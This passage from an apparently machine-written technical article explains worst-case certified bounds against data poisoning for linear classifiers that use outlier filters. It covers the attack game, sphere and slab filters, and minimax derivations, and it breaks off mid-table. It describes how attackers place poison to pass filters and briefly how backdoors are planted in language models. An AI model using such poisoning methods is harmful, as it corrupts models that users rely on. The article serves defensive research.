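# Worst-case guarantees for learners that remove outliers before training on poisoned data

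## Poisoned training data, outlier removal and worst-case bounds

Data poisoning is the adding or altering of training examples to make the trained model perform badly. It is a risk wherever outsiders can supply training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to poison a dataset. An outsider can leave corrupted data on the web for bots to collect, or send it directly to whoever assembles the dataset. In federated learning, where many users' devices jointly train one model, a user has complete control over the data that their own device contributes. According to a taxonomy by the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers showed that spam messages padded with words from ordinary mail could teach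 a spam filter to block ordinary mail.

A common defense against poisoned training data is data sanitization, in which the learner uses a rule called a filter to delete points that look abnormal, then fits a model to the rest. An attacker who knows the filter will choose points that pass it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the harm such points can still do by computing an upper limit on the learner's loss. The limit holds approximately for every choice of poisoned points, as long as a few assumptions are true.

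### The game between attacker and defender

The theory treats poisoning as a game with a fixed order of moves.

1. Chance supplies n labeled points from a distribution p\*. These are the clean training data.
2. The attacker studies them and adds εn points of their own choosing.
3. The defender receives the mixture, with nothing to mark which points are which, applies the filter and trains a model on what is left.
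4. The defender incurs the test loss, which is the model's expected loss on fresh points from p\*. The attacker wants this number high and the defender wants it low.

The poisoned fraction ε is the attacker's budget, measured relative to the number of clean points. With ε = 0.03 and 100 clean points, the attacker adds three points, which make up 3/103 of the combined data, slightly less than 3%. The difference grows with ε. At ε = 0.3, poisoned points make up 23% of the combined data.

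Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the clean data and of the defender's algorithm, including the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes that the attacker also knows the test set. Few real attackers know this much, but security engineers have long considered it bad practice to rely on secrecy, and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system from outside. An upper bound that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against all others, though it may be more pessimistic than a given situation warrants.

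### A small example: the mean of 100 points

Suppose the learner's whole task is to estimate a mean. The 100 clean points have their mean at the origin, and the attacker adds three points, all at distance r in the same direction. The new mean lies at

(100 · 0 + 3 · r) / 103 = 3r/103 ≈ 0.03r

from the old one. At r = 10 the mean moves by 0.29, and at r = 1,000 by 29. Nothing in the arithmetic limits r, so without a filter the attacker can put the mean anywhere. Even one point would do. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, uses exactly this observation to show that the ordinary average has no robustness to contamination at all.

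If the defender discards every point farther than R from the origin, and all the clean points lie within that radius, the attacker's three points must have r ≤ R and can move the mean by at most 3R/103. For a general budget ε, the limit is εR/(1 + ε). The damage is bounded because the filter limits how far away each poisoned point can be, and the budget how many there are. Points that pull in different directions partly cancel, so the mean moves most when they all pull the same way. The formula is therefore a worst-case guarantee for every arrangement of the poisoned points, without requiring a list of attacks.

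It can also be weak. In d dimensions, a typical point from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 along each axis lies about √d from the mean, so a filter needs a radius of about √d to keep the clean data. In 10,000 dimensions that radius is 100, and three added points can shift the mean by 2.9, nearly three times the standard deviation of the data along any single axis. Kamath describes the same growth with √d for the simple method of discarding distant points and averaging the rest. The problem, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, is that outliers in high dimensions can move the mean a long way even though none of them looks unusual by itself. They also state that no estimator of a Gaussian mean can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times ε, however much data is collected.

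An attacker who can replace points can move the mean further than one who can only add them. If the attacker deletes three clean points at distance R on one side of the origin and puts three poisoned points at distance R on the other side, the total shifts by 6R and the count stays at 100, so the mean moves by 0.06R, about twice as far as before. Much of robust statistics assumes this stronger attacker. In the definition of Diakonikolas and Kane, the adversary inspects the samples, removes up to a fraction ε of them and substitutes arbitrary points. (Their ε is a share of the whole dataset.) In an older model, due to the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary only adds points and does so without seeing the clean sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that an attacker who sees the data and replaces points can simulate one who sees the data and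 adds them. A guarantee against replacement therefore also covers addition, but a guarantee against addition need not cover replacement.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that a statistical task solvable against an adversary who has not seen the clean sample is also solvable, with a polynomially larger sample, against one who has. This result concerns what some learner could achieve, so seeing the data first may still help an attacker a lot against a particular filter and learner.

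Steinhardt and colleagues assume an attacker who sees everything but can only add data. They chose this attacker because systems constantly take in new product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, whereas changing stored records would require breaking into the system first.

### Filters and their feasible sets

A filter's feasible set F contains every pair of an input x and a label y that would survive the filter, whether or not the pair occurs in the data. The defender trains only on points in F, so the attacker gains nothing by placing a point outside it. F can also exclude points that violate the data format, such as images with pixel values outside the range 0 to 1 or documents with negative or fractional word counts.

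Two filters recur throughout the theory. Both apply to a task with two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and both use the class means μ₊ and μ₋. The sphere filter keeps a point if it is close enough to the mean of its own class:

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter measures only displacement along the line that joins the two class means:

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y.

Here μ₋y is the mean of the opposite class, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The defender chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y, usually so that the filter drops a certain share of the data. The slab formula does not divide by the distance between the means, so s_y equals the permitted displacement multiplied by that distance.

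Each filter removes points that the other misses. Suppose the class means are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere has radius 3, and the slab allows a displacement of 1, which makes s_y = 4. A point at (−0.5, 0) with the label +1 passes the sphere because it is only 2.5 from its class mean, but the slab removes it because it is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the classes and too far from its mean along the line between them. A point at (2, 50) with the same label passes the slab because it has no displacement along that line, but the sphere removes it. Defenders can use both filters, in which case F is the set of points that pass both.

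The attacker's options also depend on where μ₊ and μ₋ come from. In a fixed filter, F does not depend on the poisoned data. For example, a filter might admit only documents made up of words from an approved list. An oracle filter is a fixed filter that uses the true clean distribution, such as the true class means. Real defenders don't know these, so they can't deploy an oracle filter, but Steinhardt and colleagues argue that it is worth studying because if even an oracle can be attacked, ordinary defenders should worry.

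A fitted filter is one that a defender can build in practice. As Koh and colleagues describe it, the defender estimates the filter's parameters (the class means, say) from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, uses them to construct F with thresholds that discard a chosen share of each class, deletes everything outside F, and trains on the remainder. The first step is vulnerable because the attacker's points influence the parameters of the filter that is supposed to remove them.

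A few very distant points gain little from shifting the estimated center. In the example of the mean, three points at distance 1,000 move the center by 29 but remain 971 away from it, so a filter that drops the farthest 5% of points removes them first. Larger numbers of poisoned points at moderate distances are harder to filter out. The mathematical analysis begins with the simpler case of a fixed filter.

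### Linear classifiers and their losses

The original theory uses linear classifiers, which have a list of weights θ, one for each input feature, and predict the sign of the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩. The natural measure of failure is the 0–1 error, the share of points that the model classifies wrongly. It is awkward to minimize because each point's error jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else.

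Learners therefore minimize a smoother stand-in. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

The product y⟨θ, x⟩ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Margins of 2, 0.5 and −1 give hinge losses of 0, 0.5 and 2. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the 0–1 error. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) lists the hinge loss among several commonly used losses with this property. An upper bound on the average hinge loss is therefore also an upper bound on the 0–1 error. If the average hinge loss on the test distribution is at most 0.1, the model misclassifies at most 10% of points. A bound of 1 or more does not limit the 0–1 error.

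The hinge loss is also convex in θ, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so training reliably reaches the lowest loss available, and an attacker cannot cause it to get stuck at a worse local minimum.

As in the example of the mean, how hard the poisoned points can pull on these models depends on their distance and number. For a point with a margin below 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −yx, so the point's pull on the weights is proportional to the length of x.

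Training loss is the average loss on the points used for fitting, and test loss is the expected loss on fresh points from p\*. The defender wants low test loss but can compute only training loss from the data. With enough clean data and a limit on the size of the weights, the average loss on the clean training points stays close to the test loss.

### Attacks on average accuracy, targeted attacks and backdoors

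Test loss is an average, so a bound on it concerns attacks meant to raise that average. NIST calls these availability attacks because they degrade the model for everyone and can make it unusable. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* compares them to denial of service. A targeted attack changes the model's prediction on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone, so the system appears to work for most users, as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image, and the attacker must later present an input that contains the trigger.

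A ceiling on average loss gives little protection against targeted and backdoor attacks. If the certified error is 4%, the model may be wrong on 40 of every 1,000 test cases. The bound does not restrict which 40, and a targeted attacker may need only one. A backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one on p\*, because inputs with the trigger hardly ever occur there.

Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Because 250 documents make up a smaller fraction of a larger training set, a tiny ε does not guarantee safety from every kind of poisoning. This is consistent with bounds that scale with ε, since those bounds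 apply to average loss.

### Why passing known attacks is not enough

Testing a filter against known attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all possible attacks. Each test poisons a clean dataset by one published method and measures the loss of the model trained on the filtered data. An untested attack may succeed even if all the tested ones fail, and there are far too many ways to place even a few poisoned points to try them all.

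Koh and colleagues found that none of the earlier attacks they tested could get past the filters they considered, but attacks they designed with those filters in mind got past them and did serious damage. Similar failures have a longer history in the related field of evasion attacks, in which the adversary alters inputs at test time and leaves the training data alone. NIST describes a series of defenses against evasion that passed weak tests and then fell to stronger attacks, including 13 that a single group of researchers circumvented.

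A certificate is a computed upper bound on loss that covers every attack the stated assumptions allow, including those nobody has thought of. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues bounds the minimax loss, which is the highest training loss that an attacker confined to F can force on a learner that minimizes it, and also produces a concrete attack. If the bound is close to the loss this attack causes, the defender knows the minimax loss almost exactly. A large gap means that either the bound is loose or a better attack exists, but the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

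The calculation needs the clean data, which a defender facing a real poisoning attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present their certificates as a way to assess a defense during design, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a system already in use.

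## How the attacker's best result is reduced to a minimax training loss

A guarantee against poisoning has to limit the highest test loss that any choice of poisoned points can cause. Write D_c for the n clean points, D_p for the εn poisoned points, L(θ; S) for the summed loss of a model θ over a set of points S, and L\*(θ) for its test loss. The defender learns

θ̂ = the θ that minimizes L(θ; (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F),

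and the number to limit is the maximum of L\*(θ̂) over all D_p.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization is nested inside another. The attacker wants to maximize the test loss but can affect it only through the model, which the learner finds by minimizing the training loss. Evaluating even one candidate attack requires training a model. Koh and colleagues note that such problems are generally intractable to solve exactly.

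For very small models, however, the exact worst case can be computed. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the poisoning, every gradient step of training and the evaluation on test points as one optimization problem, whose global optimum is the exact worst case. Their attacker replaces points instead of adding them. The guarantee holds for one random seed and one ordering of the data, and they obtained exact answers only for small linear models.

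Steinhardt and colleagues take a different route and swap the test loss for something easier to bound:

max L\*(θ̂)

(i) ≈ max (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c)

(ii) ≤ max (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

(iii) ≈ max (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))

= max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) = M.

θ̃ is the model of an imaginary defender who filters the poisoned points but keeps every clean one. M is the minimax loss. It is summed over (1 + ε)n points but divided by n, so M is 1 + ε times the average loss over the mixture of clean and poisoned points.

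### Step (i): from test loss to clean training loss

Step (i) measures the learned model's loss on the clean training points instead of on fresh ones. The two losses can differ because the attacker sees the clean points before influencing the learner, and can look for a model that does well on those n points and badly elsewhere. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an overfitting attack. If the model were chosen before the clean data were drawn, the average of its n independent losses would usually be close to its expected loss.

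If the data have more features than there are clean training points, some direction is orthogonal to every clean training input. Poisoned points along that direction can move the weights in that direction without changing any score on the clean training data. Fresh points have a component in that direction, so their scores change, and the test loss can rise while the clean training loss stays the same.

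The room for this varies between datasets. MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, has 13,007 training images with 784 features each. Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, has only 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, and Koh and colleagues remark that attackers could exploit overfitting there. The IMDB dataset has 25,000 reviews with 89,527 features each.

To rule out overfitting attacks, the defender needs a bound that holds for all permitted models at once, which statisticians call uniform convergence. Steinhardt and colleagues take theirs from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. Suppose that every permitted model has ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ, every clean input has ‖x‖ ≤ R, and the loss depends only on the margin, with a slope never steeper than 1 (as for the hinge loss). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data, the test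 loss and the clean training loss of every permitted model differ by at most

ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

The formula does not depend on the poisoned points, so it holds whatever the attacker adds. Kakade and colleagues state only one direction, that test loss cannot exceed training loss by more than this amount, which is enough for an upper bound on test loss.

The first term reflects how well the permitted models can fit pure noise. We give each clean input a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the θ whose scores agree best with the signs. The best θ points along the average of the signed inputs, and its agreement is ρ times the length of that average. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel in expectation, so the average has an expected squared length of at most R²/n. The expected agreement is therefore at most ρR/√n. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound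 by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this inequality. The general theorem doubles this bound to ρR√(4/n). The second term allows for an unlucky draw of clean data and grows as δ shrinks.

The number of features does not appear in the bound either, because the limit on the norm alone restricts how far an attacker can push the weights in a direction that the clean data do not cover.

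### The size of the gap on a real dataset

Take n = 13,007 as in MNIST-1-7, δ = 0.05, and an illustrative ρR = 10. The product ρR is the largest score, positive or negative, that a permitted model can give a clean input. Then

10 · (√(4/13,007) + √(log 20/26,014)) ≈ 10 · (0.0175 + 0.0107) ≈ 0.28.

The figure rises to 0.29 if the second term allows for the fact that the hinge loss can reach 1 + ρR, or 11.

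For this dataset, Steinhardt and colleagues certified a loss below 0.1 under an oracle filter, even at ε = 0.3. The gap between training and test loss could be nearly three times that bound, so the published certificates rest on the approximation in step (i), and the theorem does not back them at this sample size. The possible gap shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 104,000 clean images, or a ρR of about 3.5. For Dogfish, with 1,800 images and ρR = 10, the gap could be as large as 0.76.

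A value of 10 may also be too low. An image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to √784 = 28. Koh and colleagues trained their classifier for these images with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² and λ = 0.01. The all-zero model has an average hinge loss of 1 and no penalty, so the trained model's penalty cannot exceed 1, and ‖θ‖ is therefore at most √200 ≈ 14. With these crude limits, ρR is almost 400 and the gap is about 11, which is too large to be useful. The trained weight vector may well be much shorter, but the theorem as stated requires a limit set before anyone sees the data.

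A defender can choose a smaller ρ, but a model with very small weights fits even clean data badly, because a point has zero hinge loss only if its margin is at least 1. Koh and colleagues saw a related effect on Enron, a dataset of spam and ordinary email. They kept their attacks fixed and varied the strength of the defender's penalty from 0.009 to 0.9. Against a fitted sphere filter, stronger penalties generally led to higher test error. If the attacks had worked by overfitting, stronger penalties should have weakened them, so they conclude that overfitting was probably not involved. This gives some support for step (i), but only for those attacks, since someone who set out to exploit overfitting would presumably choose different points.

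In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoid step (i) by analyzing a learner that trains on the whole clean distribution plus a poisoned one. They bound its error rate by the test loss of the best clean model plus ε times a term that grows with the width of the feasible set along that model's weights. The statistical difficulty returns when they relate this learner to one trained on n data points. Their theorem requires a strongly convex loss and an error rate that changes smoothly with the weights. With the sample sizes they give for the hinge loss, the bound on the difference between the two learners shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the bound of Kakade and colleagues.

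### Step (ii): adding the loss on the poisoned points

Losses such as the hinge loss are never negative, so adding the surviving poisoned points to the sum cannot make it smaller. Step (ii) is therefore valid for every model, attack and dataset. It would fail for a loss that can be negative, because poisoned points that the model fits well could then cancel some of the loss on clean points.

This step makes the problem manageable. Before it, the attacker maximizes the loss on the clean data while the learner minimizes the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Afterwards, the attacker maximizes the same combined loss that the learner minimizes, so the bilevel problem becomes an ordinary max-min problem.

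The cost is some slack, equal to ε times the average loss on the poisoned points if all of them pass the filter. A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Half the clean points are at x = 1 with the label +1, and the other half are at x = −1 with the label −1. The model is a single weight θ, and a lax sphere filter accepts anything within 3 of its class mean. The attacker puts all the poison at x = −2 with the label +1, on the edge of the feasible set. The learner then minimizes

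max(0, 1 − θ) + ε · max(0, 1 + 2θ).

At ε = 0.1 the minimum is at θ = 1, where the clean loss is zero and each poisoned point has a loss of 3, so the sum is 0.3. No feasible point has a loss above 3 at θ = 1, so no attack can force a higher sum, and M = 0.3. But this attack does no harm, because the model still classifies every clean point correctly, and the whole 0.3 is slack in the bound.

At ε = 0.6, with the poison in the same place, the learner gets a lower training loss by fitting the poison. The minimum moves to θ = −0.5, where the poisoned points have zero loss and the clean points have a loss of 1.5, so there is no longer any slack. The minimum makes this move at ε = 0.5.

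Steinhardt and colleagues saw something similar on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. Except at small ε, the model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, and the clean training loss nearly matched the upper bound. They suggest that any point that could pass the filter was easy to fit without fitting the rest of the data much worse. Koh and colleagues note that at low ε, an attack designed to maximize the combined loss may instead pick points that the learner fails to fit, leaving the clean loss low.

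An attacker cannot exploit this slack, since it only makes the ceiling too pessimistic.

### Step (iii): keeping the clean points that the filter would delete

Real filters also delete some clean points. Koh and colleagues set theirs to remove 5% of each class, and Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data. The learned model θ̂ is trained without the deleted points, but the sum in step (ii) includes them, so θ̂ does not minimize that sum. Step (iii) replaces θ̂ with θ̃, which does.

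Any error here favors the attacker. Because θ̃ has the lowest possible sum, substituting it for θ̂ can only lower the value, so M may be too small. On the points that pass the filter, θ̂ has a total loss no higher than θ̃'s, because the defender trained it on those points. It can do worse only on the deleted clean points, K, so the error is at most (1/n) L(θ̂; K). If the filter deletes 5% of the clean data and θ̂ has an average loss of 0.2 on those points, M is too low by at most 0.01. If it deletes 30% and the average loss is 1, the error could be as large as 0.3.

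The approximation is therefore good when the filter deletes few points, or points that the model would get right anyway. It is poor when the filter deletes unusual points that the model needs to learn from. For example, 5% of a company's legitimate mail might be in a second language. If the outlier filter removes all of it from the training data, a spam classifier may do badly on such mail even without an attacker. Poison can make this worse, because the deleted messages would have helped counteract it.

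A fixed filter deletes the same clean points whatever the attacker does, but an attacker might be able to influence which clean points a fitted filter deletes. Koh and colleagues leave this possibility out of their attacks and acknowledge that this favors the defender.

Once θ̃ is substituted, the formula evaluates the same sum that the learner minimizes, so the last equality follows. Points outside F have no effect, so it is enough to maximize over D_p ⊆ F. The equality requires the learner to reach the global minimum, which is possible with a convex loss but may not happen with a neural network.

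The attacker in M always uses the whole budget, because an extra point cannot lower the sum. This is less obvious for the real test error, but Suya and colleagues proved it for their distributional setting under either of two conditions. The first is that the feasible set contains all the clean data, though they point out that a filter can violate this by rejecting clean points. The second allows for a filter but requires a convex class of models, and linear classifiers with the hinge loss satisfy it.

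### What "certified" means

Replacing the two approximations with their limits gives a statement that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

L\*(θ̂) ≤ M + ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))) + (1/n) L(θ̂; K).

For MNIST-1-7 with M at 0.1 and ρR = 10, the first two terms add up to 0.38. The last term depends on the attack, so a full guarantee must cover the worst case. If the filter deletes 5% of the clean points and each has the maximum hinge loss of 11, the last term adds 0.55 and brings the total to 0.93, barely below the loss of 1 that an all-zero model has without training.

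The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues leave out the last two terms. They prove that, for this clean dataset and this fixed filter, no set of εn feasible points can force the minimum training loss above the computed ceiling. Low test loss is an assumption, though a reasonable one for MNIST-1-7, which has many more images than features. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues ran against the oracle filter raised the test error above 4%, but certificates were meant to replace this kind of evidence from known attacks.

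Other researchers use "certified" for a different guarantee, one about individual predictions. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) combine many classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data. They certified the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on the full MNIST set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by reusing each training point in several classifiers. These guarantees don't depend on training loss being close to test loss, but they apply only to learners built this way, not to one that filters its data and trains a single model.

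### Assessing a design and guaranteeing a deployed model

A defender under attack cannot compute M, because its definition uses only the clean data. If the defender used the received mixture in place of D_c, M would limit only the effect of any poison added later. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues also starts from the original dataset. A defender can compute Levine and Feizi's guarantee on data that may already contain poison, because it covers deletions as well as insertions. Deleting the poisoned points would give back the clean dataset, and the certified prediction would be the same.

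Clean data are available at the design stage. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that someone building an image classifier could compute M for the planned filter on several known image datasets. Low values would give some confidence in the eventual system, to the extent that its data resemble those datasets.

The defender can still use part of the argument after deployment. In Koh and colleagues' version of step (ii), the average loss on the clean points is at most (1 + ε) times the average loss on the clean and poisoned points together. The defender can measure the second average after training. If it is 0.05 and ε is at most 0.03, the average loss on the clean training points is at most 0.0515, as long as the filter has deleted no clean points. This check applies only to the poison present in the data. The defender also has to know a limit on ε and still needs step (i) to get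 from the clean training loss to the test loss. The check comes too late to help choose a filter. For that, the defender needs M, which Steinhardt and colleagues bound with an algorithm that alternates between finding the worst feasible point and updating the model.

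## Computing the bound for a fixed filter

M is hard to compute directly because every set of poisoned points has its own best model, and there are far too many sets to try. Reversing the order of play makes the problem easier. Suppose the learner has to announce a model θ before the attacker picks any points. Going first cannot help the learner, so

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

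≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

Against an announced θ, the attacker has an easy task. Nothing the attacker does can change the loss on the clean points, and each poisoned point adds its own loss regardless of where the others are. The best choice is therefore to find the one feasible point with the highest loss and use it εn times. After division by n, those εn copies count as ε times the loss of one point. The second line is then the lowest value of

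U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

where ℓ is the loss on a single point. Steinhardt and colleagues obtain their certificates by minimizing this function.

### Every model gives a valid bound

For any model θ₀ that the learner is allowed to choose and any attack within F, the learner's minimum training loss is at most the loss of θ₀ on the same data, which is at most U(θ₀). This holds for every attack, so M ≤ U(θ₀).

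The bound holds however θ₀ was found, though a poor optimizer makes it loose. Checking a published certificate requires only θ₀, the clean data and a description of F. The checker adds up the n losses on the clean data, finds the largest loss at any point in F, and combines the two. The defender uses θ₀ only to prove the bound and never deploys it.

The all-zero model has a hinge loss of 1 on every point, so U(0) = 1 + ε for any filter. Suya and colleagues use the best clean model in a similar formula, and they point out that another model may give a tighter bound. Minimizing U over θ accounts for both the clean loss and the width of the feasible set.

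The check does require the exact inner maximum or an overestimate of it. If a solver stops at a point that is not quite the worst, the computed U(θ₀) is too low and M may exceed it. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) face the same concern about numerical error in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, where they use a numerical solver to limit the range of the model's weights. They widen each limit by about one part in a million, but still describe the limits as accurate only to the solver's precision, not as certified.

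### A one-dimensional example

Half the clean points are at x = 2 with the label +1, and half are at x = −2 with the label −1. The filter accepts any point within r of its class mean, and ε = 0.1. The model is a single weight θ, and we can assume θ ≥ 0 because a negative weight only makes U larger here.

The clean loss is max(0, 1 − 2θ). The worst feasible point with the label +1 is at x = 2 − r, as far as possible toward the other class, and its loss is 1 + (r − 2)θ if r is at least 2. The worst point with the label −1 is its mirror image and has the same loss. Therefore

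U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.1 · (1 + (r − 2)θ).

Increasing θ from zero lowers the clean loss at a rate of 2 and raises the poisoned term at a rate of 0.1(r − 2). As long as r is below 22, the clean loss falls faster, so U decreases until θ = 0.5, where the clean loss reaches zero. After that, U can only stay level or rise. The lowest value is

U\* = 0.1 · (1 + (r − 2)/2) = εr/2,

which is 0.15 at r = 3 and 0.4 at r = 8. Beyond r = 22, any positive weight costs more on the poisoned point than it saves on the clean ones, so the best model is θ = 0 and the bound stays at 1.1. For r below 2, every feasible point is on the correct side of zero, and a large enough weight brings U down to zero.

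The bound is exact in this example. When r is between 2 and 22, poison at the edge of the filter forces a training loss of exactly εr/2, so M = U\*. When r is greater than 22, poison at a distance of 22 from its class mean forces a loss of 1.1, and widening the filter further doesn't help the attacker.

For r below 22, however, the learner always ends up with zero clean loss, because the poisoned points pull the weight down with a force of at most 0.1(r − 2), too little to overcome the clean points' pull of 2. The whole bound is therefore slack, which comes from counting the loss on the poisoned points.

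Past r = 22, poison at the edge of the filter makes the weight negative, and the model then misclassifies every clean point. Suya and colleagues found a similar switch when they derived the optimal attack on two overlapping Gaussian classes in one dimension. They restricted the weight to +1 or −1 and let the learner choose the boundary's position. If the range of permitted inputs is wide enough, the optimal attack reverses the sign of the weight, so a model with a clean error of 2% would have an error of 98%. With a narrower range, the attack can only shift the boundary.

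### The worst point under the sphere and slab filters

With more features, finding the worst feasible point is an optimization problem of its own. The hinge loss is highest where the margin is lowest, so for each label y we solve

minimize y⟨θ, x⟩ subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y,

and keep whichever of the two solutions has the higher loss. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The objective is linear in x, the slab adds two linear constraints, and the sphere adds a quadratic one.

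If the filter is a sphere alone, the answer is a formula. The attacker starts at the class mean and moves a distance r_y straight against the weights, so the worst loss is

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

The last term resembles the penalty on large weights that many learners already use. It penalizes large weights heavily when the sphere is wide, because the attacker can exploit each of them.

The slab also limits movement along the line between the class means. Let D be the distance between the means, and let θ∥ and θ⊥ be the lengths of the components of θ parallel and perpendicular to that line. The attacker moves a distance a along the line, where a is the smaller of s_y/D and r_yθ∥/‖θ‖, and a distance √(r_y² − a²) perpendicular to it. In the formula for the worst loss, aθ∥ + √(r_y² − a²) · θ⊥ replaces r_y‖θ‖.

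In the earlier example, the class means are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere has radius 3, and the slab permits a displacement of 1. For the model θ = (0.5, 0), the worst loss is 1.5 under the sphere alone and 0.5 with the slab added. For θ = (0.5, 0.5), the slab lowers the worst loss only from 2.12 to 1.91, because the attacker can still move points along the second feature. The slab therefore helps most when the model relies mainly on the direction that separates the class means.

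For their image datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues left out the requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. This enlarges F, so the certificate is still valid but may be higher than necessary.

### Word counts and other whole numbers

In text data, each feature counts how often a word occurs, so x must consist of non-negative whole numbers. Adding this requirement gives an integer quadratic program, which can take far too long to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues drop the requirement when they compute the upper bound, which lets the hypothetical attacker use fractional word counts such as 0.3. The enlarged set still contains every real document, so the maximum over it is at least as high as the true maximum, and U(θ) remains an upper bound.

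Other researchers use the same argument. Costa and colleagues treat medical scores from 1 to 10 as continuous and note that the optimum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on what realizable attacks can achieve. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) obtains an upper bound by letting poisoned points coincide with one another and with existing data, both of which the original problem forbids.

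Allowing fractional word counts can greatly increase how far the attacker can move the score when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the class mean is close to zero for every word, the sphere has radius 10, and the model gives all words the same weight w, in the direction that favors the attacker. A real document containing k different words once each is about √k from the mean, so the filter accepts at most 100 words, and they move the score by 100w. Repeating a word increases the distance faster than adding a new one. With fractions, the attacker can include a little of all d words in the vocabulary and move the score by 10√d · w. For Enron, with 5,166 words in the version that Steinhardt and colleagues used, this is about 719w. For IMDB, with 89,527 words, it is about 2,992w, or 30 times what a real document could achieve. A learner that minimizes U can choose different weights, which limits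 the effect on the final bound.

Lower bounds on M must come from points that could actually occur. A document with 0.3 of a word is not a possible attack, so the loss it causes cannot be used as a lower bound. A point with whole-number word counts gives a valid lower bound even if it is not quite the worst one, but in that case its loss cannot replace the inner maximum in U.

The same framework works for filters other than the sphere and slab if an algorithm can efficiently maximize the loss over F. For margin-based losses, this means maximizing a linear function of x for each label, which is often possible even when F is discrete.

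### Alternating between the worst point and the model

Steinhardt and colleagues minimize U with a short procedure, their Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the clean data, F, the poisoned fraction ε, the limit ρ on the length of the weight vector, and a step size η. It starts with θ = 0, a running total z = 0 and a scale λ = 1/η, and then repeats these steps εn times:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ.
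2. Compute U(θ) from that loss, and record it if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the average clean loss plus ε times the gradient of the loss at the worst point.
4. Subtract g from z. If λ is less than ‖z‖/ρ, raise it to that value. Set the new θ to z/λ.

The algorithm returns U\*, the lowest value of U found, and the εn points from step 1. While λ stays at 1/η, each round moves θ by −ηg, as in ordinary gradient descent. Raising λ keeps the weights within the limit ρ and makes later steps smaller. Each round requires one pass over the clean data and one quadratic program per label.

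The one-dimensional example is small enough to follow by hand. We use r = 8, 110 clean points, η = 0.25 and ρ = 1. With ε = 0.1, there are 11 poisoned points and therefore 11 rounds. At θ = 0 all feasible points have the same loss, so we assume the procedure picks one at the edge of the filter.

| Round | θ | Clean loss | Worst feasible loss | U(θ) | Lowest U so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
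| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
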